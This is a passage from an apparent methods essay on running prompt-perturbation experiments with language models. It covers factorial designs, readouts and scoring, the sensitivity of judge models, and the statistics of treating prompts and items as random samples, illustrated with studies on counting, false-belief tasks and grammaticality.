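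The balcony variant changes the height of the fall, both landing surfaces and whether the cat meant to jump. It shows that the model responds to the danger as a whole, but not which of these facts it uses. Scenes often have to change in several places to remain believable, so experimenters sometimes need a series of smaller steps between the two versions. Each variant also had only ten prompts.

### Preceding context

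Text that comes before a question can change the answer even when it contains no relevant information. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) reports an experiment where models counted the errors in a passage. When the prompt gave no number, GPT-5.4 reported 7.3 errors too many on average. When the prompt gave a number that was two too high, the model's answer matched that number every time. Its answers were closer to the truth with the false number, but this doesn't show that it found the errors more accurately. GPT and Claude models repeated the inflated number in 93–100% of their answers, and Gemini models never did.

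How a prompt is divided also matters. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* describes tests by Philippe Laban and his team, in which performance fell by 33% for recent models and 39% for earlier ones when the information for a task arrived over several messages instead of one. A conversation of several messages also contains the model's own replies, so two runs that begin identically can soon have different contexts.

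Most experimenters start a new conversation for every prompt unless they are studying the effects of context. People remember earlier questions, so psychologists instead vary the order of the questions from one participant to the next.

### Crossing the factors

An experimenter who changes the verb form and the instructions together cannot tell which affected the answer. A factorial design solves this problem by combining every version of one factor with every version of the others.

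de Langis and colleagues wrote three versions of the instructions and laid out the material in ten formats, which makes 30 prompt versions. They used all 30 for each of the 16 stories in both verb forms, so a question asked once about each story needs 16 × 2 × 30 = 960 prompts per model. Since every version occurs with both "was washing" and "washed", the researchers could estimate the effect of the verb 30 times over. A design like this can also reveal an interaction, which means that the effect of one factor depends on another. If the verb raised the rate of some answer by 20 points in half the versions and lowered it by 20 in the other half, the average effect would be zero, and an experimenter who looked only at the average would miss it. How many versions an experiment needs is a separate statistical question.

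Some factors are properties of the items, so the experimenter can vary them only by choosing different items. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer. They presented each pair in six templates and in both orders. Three templates called for the larger item and three for the smaller, so that naming the more famous item would not always give the right answer.

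Fame and size often go together, however. Mount Everest is famous because it is the highest mountain, so a model that picks the famous mountain will often be right. Lehmann and colleagues therefore classified every question by four yes-or-no features:

- whether the larger item came first
- whether it was the more famous one
- whether its name was more closely associated with words such as "longest"
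- whether the model's own numerical estimates put the two items in the right order

The four features have 16 combinations, and the researchers kept equal numbers of questions from each. Within this set, order had the largest effect on accuracy. Qwen3 1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model chose more often. Fame raised accuracy by a factor of roughly 1.1 to 1.25. Having the right numbers raised accuracy by a factor of about 1.5 in larger models, and had less effect in smaller ones.

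The method discards many questions, because every combination has to be cut to the size of the rarest one. It also controls only for features that someone has thought to measure. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) shows how easy it is to miss some. Its original task asked models to count how often a letter occurs in a word, and the researchers sampled words by the correct count. But a letter can occur three times only in a fairly long word, so word length was a strong clue to the answer. Matching the words for length still left other clues. About half of the items with a count of three involved the letter "e", and a word with no repeated letters can only have a count of one.

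In the final version, every word had exactly two repeated letters, and the letter to be counted came from a set of letters that occurred at every count. Probes trained to read the count from each model's activations beat predictions based on the word alone in 14 of 16 models with the new items, but in only 2 with the original items, whose flaws had hidden the signal.

### Perturbations derived from a theory

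Many experimenters choose their variations by guesswork or by copying a human study. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, derived theirs from the way language models learn. A model that has learned to predict internet text should lean towards common text whenever it is unsure of an answer. Bayes' rule expresses the idea:

P(answer | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | answer) × P(answer).

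How common an answer is in text can lead a model to the wrong answer, even when the prompt determines the correct one. Suppose a list has 29 items, but the model counts them imperfectly, so that the evidence favours 29 over 30 by only 3 to 1. If 30 is six times as common in text as 29, the combined odds are 2 to 1 in favour of 30, and the model will usually give the wrong number.

This would explain why GPT-4, in 2023, counted 30 letters so much more reliably than 29. A single pair of numbers is weak evidence, so McCoy and colleagues looked for every number up to 100 that was at least twice as frequent in text as each of its four nearest neighbours. They compared accuracy on these numbers with accuracy on the neighbours, two smaller and two larger, so that the average size was the same in both groups. GPT-4 was still much more accurate on the frequent numbers. But these numbers are often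 round, so the comparison cannot fully separate frequency from roundness.

The same theory predicts that a model will do better on a common task than on a rare one of equal complexity. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When told to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. No single result like this is decisive, but the researchers predicted the direction of the effects in advance and found them in many unrelated tasks.

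Later models are much better at these tasks, which makes the effect harder to detect. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested OpenAI's o1. It decoded simple ciphers with 92% accuracy when the answer was the most probable kind of text and 47% when it was the least probable. On several other tasks, o1 did equally well on common and rare versions, possibly because both were too easy. When the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i", o1 was more accurate in alphabetical order than in reverse.

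They did not test o1 on counting, but *The Position Curse* (2026) later tested newer models. The 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 counted lists of up to 20 items without error, while the 2-billion version was right 78% of the time. Looking for the old effect in a strong model would therefore require longer lists. Models that count actions in videos still favour common numbers somewhat. *RepProbe* (2026) found a correlation of 0.41 between how often these models gave a number and how common the number word is.

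Frequency in text is probably not the whole explanation. When Ait Hou and colleagues gave seven open models identical lists, Qwen 2.5 32B counted every 10-item list correctly but only 5% of 11-item lists, and it often replaced an odd number with a nearby even one. OLMo's wrong answers clustered on a few mid-range numbers, and Llama usually gave counts that were too low. If the models were defaulting to the most common numbers in similar training text, we would expect their mistakes to be more alike.

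Another way to study such a preference is to remove the evidence altogether. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave three small models strings of random letters and had them identify the cipher shift that had produced each string. There was no hidden message, so all 26 shifts were equally plausible. The researchers compared each shift's log-probability with that of a reference shift, and modelled the difference as

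difference = standing preference + evidence in the prompt + noise.

With random strings the evidence term is zero, so averaging over many strings leaves the standing preference. All three models favoured some shifts over others, each in its own pattern. Cheng and colleagues stress that the preference summarises behaviour and need not correspond to anything the model stores. If a model favours a shift of 13, for example, it is unclear whether this reflects knowledge of ciphers or a general preference for the number. Having the model choose among the same 26 numbers for another purpose could test this.

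### A worked case: false-belief stories

The debate over whether language models keep track of what other people believe involves all of these design problems. Psychologists test this ability in children with false-belief stories. In one type, a bag contains popcorn but is labelled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside it, reads the label. A child who distinguishes Sam's belief from the facts will answer that Sam expects chocolate.

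In early 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that a version of GPT-3.5 solved more than 90% of such tasks. A model might do this by tracking beliefs, but it might also have learned that in stories of this kind the answer is whatever is written on the label. His 2024 study, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, used a stricter test. Each of its 40 tasks combined a false-belief story with three similar stories in which the character's belief is true, along with reversed versions of all four. A model had to get all eight right to solve the task. The same version of GPT-3.5 solved only 20% of these tasks, and GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-old children.

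In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), Tomer Ullman altered the original stories. In one version the bag is transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn. In others, Sam cannot read the label, a trusted friend has already told her what is inside, or she filled the bag herself. GPT-3.5 still answered that Sam believed the label. Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average score, because a system that tracks beliefs should handle changes this simple.

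The transparent bag, however, requires more than tracking a belief. The model has to infer that Sam can see through the plastic, that she will recognise the popcorn, and that she will believe what she sees rather than the label. A model could represent beliefs well and still fail at any of these steps. *Testing Theory of Mind in Large Language Models and Humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) found evidence for this worry. GPT models did badly on Ullman's alterations, but human participants also failed on half of them. Psychologists have given altered analogy problems to both people and models, too.

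Strachan and colleagues also wrote more controlled variants of a different test, in which someone says something hurtful without knowing a crucial fact. Llama 2 70B had outscored people on the original stories, where the correct answer was always that the speaker did not know. The new stories varied how likely the speaker was to know the fact, and the results suggested that the model had a general bias towards answering that people do not know things. It had scored highly on the original test because that test never penalised this bias.

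Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues revisited the transparent-bag story later in 2024, in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*. They changed the story in small steps, each testing a specific reason why a model might fail. Their results suggested that models often failed because they did not infer that a person who sees a transparent container also recognises what is in it.

A two-by-two design could separate the rival explanations directly. One factor is whether Sam can see the popcorn. The other is whether the story states this outright or leaves it to be inferred:

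| | Sam cannot see the popcorn | Sam can see the popcorn |
|---|---|---|
| Stated outright | "Sam cannot see the popcorn inside." | "Sam can see the popcorn inside." |
| Left to be inferred | "The bag is opaque." | "The bag is transparent." |

Within each row the two sentences form a minimal pair, and "popcorn" occurs equally often in both stories. The model then completes a sentence about what Sam believes is in the bag. The explanations predict different patterns:

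| If the model | Cannot see | Can see | Opaque | Transparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks beliefs and makes the inference | chocolate | popcorn | chocolate | popcorn |
| Tracks beliefs but misses the inference | chocolate | popcorn | chocolate | chocolate |
| Repeats the familiar answer | chocolate | chocolate | chocolate | chocolate |
| Reports what is really in the bag | popcorn | popcorn | popcorn | popcorn |

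A model may answer "chocolate" to Ullman's transparent-bag story because it fails to infer that Sam can see the popcorn, or because it repeats the familiar answer. The version stating that Sam can see the popcorn separates these explanations, since only a model repeating the familiar answer would still answer "chocolate".

The experimenter should cross these four stories with nuisance variations. Swapping the popcorn and the chocolate guards against a preference for one word, and changing which of them the story mentions first guards against an effect of order. Together, these variations turn the four stories into 16 prompts, before any paraphrases. A separate question, whether Sam can see what is in the bag, would test the inference by itself. It should be asked in a new conversation, since answering it first would put the missing step in the model's context. The experiment also needs new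 characters, containers and contents, because the original stories and Ullman's alterations have been public since 2023, and a recent model may have learned the answers to both.

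## Recording and scoring the answers

Suppose a model reads the story of the transparent bag and answers "popcorn". When the question is reworded, it answers "Sam can see that it isn't chocolate". Both answers imply that Sam doesn't believe the label, but a program that searches for the word "popcorn" would mark only the first as correct. The experimenter would then record that rewording the question made the model fail, when it had only changed how the model phrased its answer.

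A readout is the researcher's way of getting an answer from the model. Each of the common ones rests on a different assumption:

| Readout | What it assumes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | The scorer recognises every form of the same answer | The model words its answer in an unexpected way |
| Forced choice | The options include what the model would have answered | The model favours a label or position, or would have given an answer that is not listed |
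| Rating | The model uses the scale in the same way throughout | The model favours certain numbers, or new instructions shift its use of the scale |
| Log-probability of a sentence | Of two matched sentences, the better one is the likelier text | The sentences differ in length or word frequency, or are unlike anything the model would write |
| Question about language | The model can apply its knowledge of language to a quoted sentence | The model cannot handle the question itself |

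Forced choice can reveal a preference that doesn't show up in free text, because a model may find the correct answer more probable than the listed alternative even if it would rarely write it. But forced choice can also mislead when the model's favoured answer isn't listed. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) used problems such as finding the price of a coat when a coat and a chair cost $13 together and the coat is $10 cheaper. The correct answer is $1.50 and the intuitive one is $3. The small models favoured other answers over both of these, but they gave the correct answer a slightly higher probability than the intuitive one. Larger models strongly preferred the intuitive answer, so the small models seem to reason better on this measure.

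A bias towards one label is easier to correct. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, presented each pair of sentences in both orders and added up the log-probabilities of the correct labels. Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 0.9 when A is correct and 0.6 when B is correct. It chooses A both times, so counting its choices shows no preference between the sentences. Adding log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, which gives 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 for the correct labels and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for the wrong ones. The model therefore prefers the correct sentence despite its bias towards A.

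The log-probability of a whole sentence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it:

log P(sentence) = Σ log P(token i | earlier text).

A sentence's score is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities. Each is zero or negative, so longer sentences usually score lower. Researchers therefore compare minimal pairs of similar length or divide the total by the number of tokens. Neither method removes the effect of a sentence's style.

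### How much sensitivity comes from the scoring

Many studies that report high sensitivity to prompts used fixed rules to score the answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested how much of this sensitivity the rules create. They ran seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. The templates varied the instructions, the option labels and the way the prompt asked for an answer, but not the questions. Where a fixed rule was available, they compared its scores with those of a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The judge received the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and decided whether the response matched the correct answer.

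On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under the fixed rule ranged from 25%, the level expected from guessing among four options, to 90%, depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 0.28 with the rule and 0.005 with the judge. The ranking of the four open models was also more consistent across templates, with an average correlation between templates of 0.30 under the rule and 0.92 under the judge.

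This weakens some of the earlier reports. Gemma-2's written answers were right about 90% of the time under every template, but a researcher with only the rule-based scores would have concluded that it knew the answers under one template and was guessing under another.

However, this comparison changes both the scoring method and the output being scored. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the fixed rule compared the log-probabilities of the options, whereas the judge read the model's written answers. The fall from 0.28 to 0.005 is therefore partly due to the difference in output, and it shows that option probabilities can depend heavily on the template. The mathematics benchmark MATH is a cleaner test because both methods scored written answers. A rule that recognised equivalent expressions gave rankings as steady as the judge's, with average correlations of 0.96 for both, so a fixed rule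 can work well if it covers the forms a correct answer may take.

A steady average can also hide changes in individual answers, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. For each benchmark, human annotators checked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The share of questions the model got right under some templates and wrong under others ranged from 12% to 48% across benchmarks. Fairly rare changes can produce such figures, since if each template had an independent 5% chance of changing the outcome, 46% of questions would change at least once. But a researcher whose argument depends on particular items, such as the comparison of 49 with 51, cannot rely on the average.

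### Sensitivity that remains

Hua and colleagues reworded the instructions, but rewording the question itself may have a larger effect. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) tested two 7-billion-parameter models on about 600 science questions. Each model answered the original questions and paraphrases written by the other model, with the answer options unchanged. Accuracy was 6 to 10 percentage points lower on the paraphrases.

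Some of that fall may not be due to wording. The automatic checks required a paraphrase to be long enough and to differ from the original, but did not test whether it kept the meaning. Navarro Carranza found paraphrases that added or dropped information, and also found some errors that seemed to come from the strict answer format.

Wording can matter more in open-ended tasks. *AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026) asked ten models to describe an alien creature, using six wordings of the request. Three judge models then counted how many of ten biological features, such as symmetry and locomotion, differed in kind from those of Earth animals. Correlations between the models' rankings under different wordings ran from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75. The judges agreed closely with one another, so scoring errors probably don't explain the differences between rankings. Chance is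 a more likely explanation, because each model wrote only ten descriptions for each new wording.

One of the new wordings probably changed the meaning as well. The original began "Imagine a creature that lives on an alien planet", and the new version began "Picture an organism that lives on a planet other than Earth". All ten models scored higher with the new version, by an average of 2.4 points out of 10, whereas chance variation would have raised some scores and lowered others. "Organism" covers plants and microbes, while "creature" suggests an animal, so the models may have been responding to a different request.

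Models used to score answers are also sensitive to how their instructions are worded. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave five models five wordings of the same judging instructions, across 12 datasets. One wording asked whether a response was understandable, and another whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend". They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when judgements agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Repeating the same wording gave a kappa of 0.89, and human annotators who worked from the different wordings reached 0.80. For the models, Subasic and colleagues report an average across wordings of 0.24 in one place and 0.40 in another, both far below the human figure.

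Replacing ratings with yes-or-no judgements did not solve the problem. The wordings produced identical judgements in 32% of cases for yes-or-no tasks and 14% for ratings, but answers match by chance more often when there are only two options. After correction for chance, agreement was slightly lower for yes-or-no judgements than for ratings.

These results do not overturn those of Hua and colleagues, whose judge had a reference answer and agreed closely with human annotators. A second judge model gave nearly the same scores, although that check did not vary the judge's instructions. However, a reference answer does not guarantee a stable judge. When Subasic and colleagues had models rate answers against a reference on a scale from 1 to 5, kappa across wordings was 0.85 for GPT-oss-120B and only 0.20 for Qwen3-VL.

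One remedy is to use several wordings and accept a rating only if more than half of them produce it. On a set of rated conversations, doing this with five wordings raised the correlation with human scores from 0.47 to 0.62. But this method drops every item for which no rating gets a majority. Averaging the five ratings, which keeps all the items, gave a correlation of 0.55, so about half of the gain may come from dropping items.

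### Scoring an option by its best wording

Scoring by log-probability requires no judge, but the log-probability of an option depends on its wording as well as its content. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, measured this effect by training two small English models. They trained one on ordinary English text and the other on the same text translated into Spanish and back, so both saw the same facts in different words. Yet the first model scored 2.3 points higher on ARC-Easy, a set of relatively easy science questions, and 4.4 points higher on HellaSwag, where a model chooses the best continuation of a short passage.

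Their scoring method, ParaEval, gives each option several wordings. Another model writes five paraphrases of every option, and the option's score is the highest log-probability among all its versions:

score of option i = max over j of log P(version j of option i | question).

The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. The wrong options need paraphrases too, because otherwise the correct one has more chances to get the highest score. When Janeiro and colleagues paraphrased only the correct option, accuracy rose by about 8 to 14 points.

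With ParaEval, the gap on ARC-Easy shrank to 0.1 points, and on HellaSwag the model trained on retranslated text moved 1.3 points ahead. Scores did not always rise; the first model's fell from 72.3% to 70.4% on ARC-Easy, which suggests that some wrong options had been easy to reject because they were badly worded.

Summing log-probabilities introduces its own bias towards short texts, and the paraphrases vary in length by design. The models gave "Streak test" a higher score than "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile", for example, perhaps only because it is shorter. Shortening an option can also remove a detail that distinguishes it from the others.

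ParaEval also tests only whether the model favours the correct option in at least one wording. This suits a researcher who wants to know whether the model has the information at all. To claim that a representation does not depend on wording, the researcher would also have to report how much the score varies across paraphrases.

### Direct questions and probabilities

A researcher can find out which verb a model prefers after "The keys to the cabinet" by comparing the probabilities it assigns to "is" and "are", or by quoting the phrase and asking the model which word is most likely to come next. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared the two methods in six models, the largest from the GPT-3.5 family. The tests covered word prediction, plausibility and grammar. Comparing probabilities nearly always worked at least as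 well as asking the model. The two methods agreed less as the questions became less like ordinary word prediction.

The methods can disagree because they set the model different tasks. Comparing probabilities only requires the model to continue a sentence, while asking it a question requires it to interpret the question, apply its grammatical knowledge to a quoted phrase and report the result. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to such a question is not good evidence that a model lacks the grammatical knowledge. Researchers often have to rely on questions anyway, because most companies do not give outsiders the probabilities needed for the comparison.

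The disagreement persists even in models that handle the questions well. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Both methods identified the grammatical sentence in a pair with high accuracy, and models with at least 70 billion parameters did better when asked directly, but the kappa between the two methods was only about 0.25. High accuracy does not ensure a high kappa. If two methods are each right on 90% of the items and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 82% of the items but have a kappa of 0.

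Song and colleagues also tested whether a model's answers are introspective, meaning that they report the model's own probabilities. Any two competent models agree to some extent about grammar, so a correlation between answers and probabilities is not enough to show introspection. The researchers therefore tested whether a model's answers predicted its own probabilities better than those of a near-twin, such as a copy trained from a different random start, and found that they did not. They again found no advantage when they repeated the test with word prediction, using nonsense sentences and random strings of words so that no correct answer could make the models agree. These are null results, and other models might behave differently, but a researcher should not treat a model's judgement of a sentence as a reading of the probability it gives that sentence.

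Forced choice is sometimes a better measure than probabilities. Pasternak tested whether 17 models understand emphasis. After "Who did Phil give a book to?", the answer "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is natural, while "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. Every model gave the natural sentence the higher probability more often than chance, but in the larger Gemma 4 models forced choice was clearly more accurate, reaching 95% in the best case.

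Pasternak suspected that a model rarely capitalises a word for emphasis without being asked, so both sentences are improbable and the difference between their probabilities is noisy. In a forced choice, the model only has to read the capitals. If this is right, stranger markers should reduce accuracy more when it is measured by probabilities than by forced choice. Pasternak tested this by replacing the capitals and other standard markers with random symbols, as in "$:#book#:$". Accuracy fell under both methods, but less under forced choice. Forced choice significantly outperformed probabilities in 12 combinations of model and prompt, up from five with the standard markers. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested inferences from scalar words such as "some", also found that questions generally did better than probabilities.

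Pasternak proposes that probabilities measure something like production, while questions measure something like comprehension. If so, the two measures can disagree without either being wrong, and researchers who make a claim about how a model represents grammar should specify whether it concerns the sentences the model writes, those it reads, or both. Behaviour alone cannot show which readout, such as forced choice or free association, comes closest to the model's activations.

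### Task demands in smaller models

Task demands are what a test requires beyond the ability under study, and they differ from difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test more difficult, while turning the sums into stories about apples adds a demand, because the model must also extract the sum from the story. The same problem arises in developmental psychology. Infants of 6 to 9 months look towards objects that an adult names, so a test that required them to speak would miss their knowledge of the words. If a person or a model can't follow the instructions, failing the test is only weak evidence that they lack the ability.

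Hu and Frank asked whether task demands hold back weaker models more than stronger ones. They tested 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, none of them trained to follow instructions. For digit-pattern puzzles and problems like the one about the coat, they compared having the model write the answer with having it choose among options. For word prediction and grammar, they compared asking the model direct questions with measuring the probabilities it assigned. The less demanding method generally gave better results, and its advantage was smaller in larger models. This difference by size was statistically significant for three of the four abilities, but not for problems like the one about the coat.

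Training had a similar effect. In checkpoints saved during the training of one 7-billion-parameter model, the less demanding methods revealed abilities earlier. A demanding method can therefore make an ability seem to appear suddenly at a certain size or stage of training, when the model has only become able to handle the demands of the test.

In a prompt perturbation experiment, a diagnostic variation can fail to change the answer either because the model does not represent the distinction or because it cannot use the distinction in the required format. A simple control is to ask a question in the same format about something the model certainly knows. If the model fails this question too, its failure on the main question is only weak evidence that it does not represent the distinction.

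### Telling a changed answer from a changed format

Suppose a model sees "Which is larger? (A) 49 (B) 51" and responds "B". The experimenter then rewords the instructions or swaps the options, and scores each new response with a rule that expects the letter B:

| Change to the prompt | New response | Score under the rule | What has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions reworded | "The larger number is fifty-one." | Wrong | The format |
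| Instructions reworded | "A" | Wrong | The answer |
| Instructions reworded | "It depends on the context." | Wrong | The model no longer answers |
| Options swapped | "A" | Wrong | The label, but not the answer |
| Options swapped | "B" | Right | The answer |

The rule treats four different outcomes as the same error and accepts a response that is now wrong. The following procedure avoids both mistakes:

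1. Before collecting any data, decide which responses count as the same answer. Here "51", "fifty-one" and the label next to 51 should all count as one.
2. Run the original prompt several times to see how much the answer varies without any change. Save every response in full.
3. Translate each response into its content, so that "A" becomes "51" if that is what A stood for in that prompt. Whoever does this, whether a person or a judge model, should not know which version of the prompt produced the response.
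4. Sort the responses into same answer, different answer and no answer. Report the last group separately, because if one wording produces more refusals than another, dropping them will bias the comparison.
5. If a model does the sorting, repeat it with several wordings of the judge's instructions. Have a person check every case where the results differ, as well as a random sample of the rest.
6. Test the apparent changes again with a second readout. If the model writes "49" after the new wording and also chooses 49 from a list in both orders, the answer has probably changed. If the change appears under only one readout, limit the claim to that readout.

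## Counting independent observations and estimating effects

*Iconicity in Large Language Models* (2025) compared guesses about invented words made by 672 people and by language models. The study lists "2278 GPT-4 Czech participants", but these are all answers from one model, which answered once for each of the 2,278 pairs that the 68 words form. The answers are also not 2,278 independent tests of the words, because every word appears in 67 pairs.

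A researcher can learn about a population from a thousand participants because people differ from one another. With a thousand answers from one model to one prompt, the researcher can only estimate how likely the model is to give each answer to that prompt. If it picks 51 over 49 in 700 of 1,000 runs, the probability is close to 70%. With a paraphrase it might be 95% or 45%, and more runs of the original prompt wouldn't reveal this. Giving the model a thousand names and biographies doesn't solve the problem because, as *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) points out, characters simulated on the same model are not independent of one another.

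Answers can also be perfectly repeatable without showing how much they depend on the prompt's wording. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a pilot study in which a judge model scored 20 responses twice and gave identical scores both times. The reliability coefficient was therefore 1.000, as it would have been however poor the scores were. A researcher has to vary the judge's instructions to learn how much the scores depend on them.

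### The variance of a mean over prompts

Suppose a researcher writes P paraphrases of a question, collects m answers to each, and averages them all. If the paraphrases are a random sample of the possible wordings, the variance of that average is

Var(mean) = σ²(prompt)/P + σ²(sample)/(Pm).

σ²(prompt) measures how much the model's underlying answer rate varies between paraphrases, and σ²(sample) measures how much its answers to the same paraphrase vary. Collecting more answers per paraphrase reduces only the sampling term.

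Take 20 paraphrases with 50 answers each, and a within-prompt correlation of 0.3. This correlation, written ρ, is the share of the total variance that lies between prompts. If the total variance is 1, the variance of the mean is 0.3/20 + 0.7/1,000 = 0.0157. For 1,000 independent answers it would be 0.001, which is 15.7 times smaller. Survey statisticians call this ratio the design effect and calculate it directly as

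1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7.

The 1,000 answers therefore carry as much information as 1,000/15.7, or about 64, independent ones. If the model picks 51 in 70% of them, a researcher who treats them as independent will report a 95% confidence interval of 67% to 73%. The correct interval is about 59% to 81%.

The same budget goes much further when it buys more paraphrases:

| Paraphrases | Answers to each | Total answers | Design effect | Equivalent independent answers |
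|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 300.7 | 3 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 15.7 | 64 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 2.2 | 45 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.7 | 270 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

With 20 paraphrases, discarding nine tenths of the answers reduces the equivalent number of independent observations only from 64 to 45. Some repetition is still useful, because with one answer per prompt a researcher cannot tell a real effect of a particular wording from chance. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) therefore runs every combination in its design three times.

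Twenty paraphrases are also rather few for estimating σ²(prompt). *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a rule of thumb that the usual corrections for grouped data need about 50 groups. With 11 to 20 groups, a test that should give false positives 5% of the time gives them 8–12% of the time.

When a model's log-probabilities are available, the researcher can read the probability of each answer directly instead of estimating it from samples. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this for questions that the model answers in its first token, without reasoning. This removes the sampling term, but in the worked example the variance falls only from 0.0157 to 0.015, and the equivalent number of independent answers rises from 64 to 67, because the error from having just 20 paraphrases remains.

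Setting the temperature to 0 also removes most of the sampling variation, but Miller advises against it unless the researcher wants to study the model at that temperature. If a model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions, temperature 0 turns each probability into either 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. Similarly, two paraphrases that give the answer "51" probabilities of 49% and 51% would produce different answers every time, making the model look far more sensitive to wording than it is.

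Ignoring the prompt term becomes more harmful as data accumulate. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) used three judge models to pick the better of two chatbot answers, with five wordings of the instructions. It then checked how often a 95% interval based on one judge and one wording contained the average over all the judges and wordings. With 100 comparisons the intervals did reasonably well, but with 2,000 they contained the average only 78% of the time, because the extra comparisons had narrowed each interval around the result for its particular wording and judge.

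### Differences between conditions

Most prompt experiments estimate a difference, such as how much more often a model errs on 49 and 51 than on 41 and 59. If the researcher uses the same paraphrases in both conditions, a wording that raises the error rate equally in both has no effect on the difference. What matters is how much the difference itself varies from one paraphrase to another:

Var(mean difference) = σ²(difference)/P + 2σ²(sample)/(Pm).

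Suppose each condition has the same variances as in the worked example, and the answer rates in the two conditions correlate at 0.8 across paraphrases. If both conditions use the same 20 paraphrases, with 50 answers per paraphrase in each condition, the 95% interval for the difference extends about 8 percentage points either way, compared with about 16 points if each condition has its own 20 paraphrases. The narrower interval is another reason to cross the factors in a design, as de Langis and colleagues did with their two verb forms. Miller recommends the same pairing when comparing two models, by having both answer the same questions.

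A model can therefore be very sensitive to wording and still give a precise estimate of an effect. The estimate can be poor if the effect grows under some wordings and shrinks under others, even when the model's average answer hardly changes. Researchers who report only how much the answers vary across paraphrases leave out the variation in the effect, which is what limits their conclusion.

### Words and items as random samples

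The same reasoning applies to the items in an experiment. In 1973 the psycholinguist Herbert Clark criticised his field for treating the words in an experiment as if they were the only words of interest, a mistake he called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells one of his examples and applies it to claims about GPT-4. Two experimenters want to know whether nouns or verbs score higher on some measure, such as reading time. Each picks words at random and tests many people. One finds that nouns score significantly higher, and the other finds that verbs do. Both results may be right for the words tested, but neither is evidence about nouns and verbs in general, because the experimenters left the chance in picking words out of their calculations.

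Forster and Dickinson's simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* showed that tests which allowed for variation among people or among words, but not both, could produce at least ten times the intended rate of false positives in extreme cases. Brain imaging has the same problem. In *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017) judged that 63 of 100 experiments should have treated their stimuli as a random sample. They also reanalysed several datasets and found that the standard method had inflated most test statistics by 50–200%.

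In their simulations, the inflation grew with the number of participants and shrank with the number of stimuli. This is worrying for prompt experiments, because extra answers take almost no effort to collect, while good new items take work to write. They also note that the standard analysis is correct when every participant sees different stimuli. The corresponding design for a language model, shown in the last row of the table, uses a different paraphrase for every answer.

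De Langis and colleagues gave each model 960 prompts, but these contained only 16 different stories. If the effect of the verb form had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across stories, the choice of stories alone would contribute a standard error of 20/√16 = 5 points, no matter how many prompt versions the researchers wrote.

A mixed-effects model handles items, prompts and models together. It combines fixed effects, which the researcher wants to estimate, with random effects, which describe how a sample of items or prompts varies. Let x be +½ in one condition and −½ in the other. Then

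score = μ + βx + a(item) + b(prompt) + c(model) + x[a′(item) + b′(prompt) + c′(model)] + noise.

The terms a, b and c, called random intercepts, let some items, prompts and models have higher scores overall. The terms a′, b′ and c′, called random slopes, let the difference between conditions vary among them. If every item appears with every prompt and model, the intercepts cancel out of the estimated difference β. With I items, P prompts and K models, its variance is roughly

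σ²(a′)/I + σ²(b′)/P + σ²(c′)/K + a term for noise.

For yes-or-no answers, the same equation usually describes the log-odds of a "yes".

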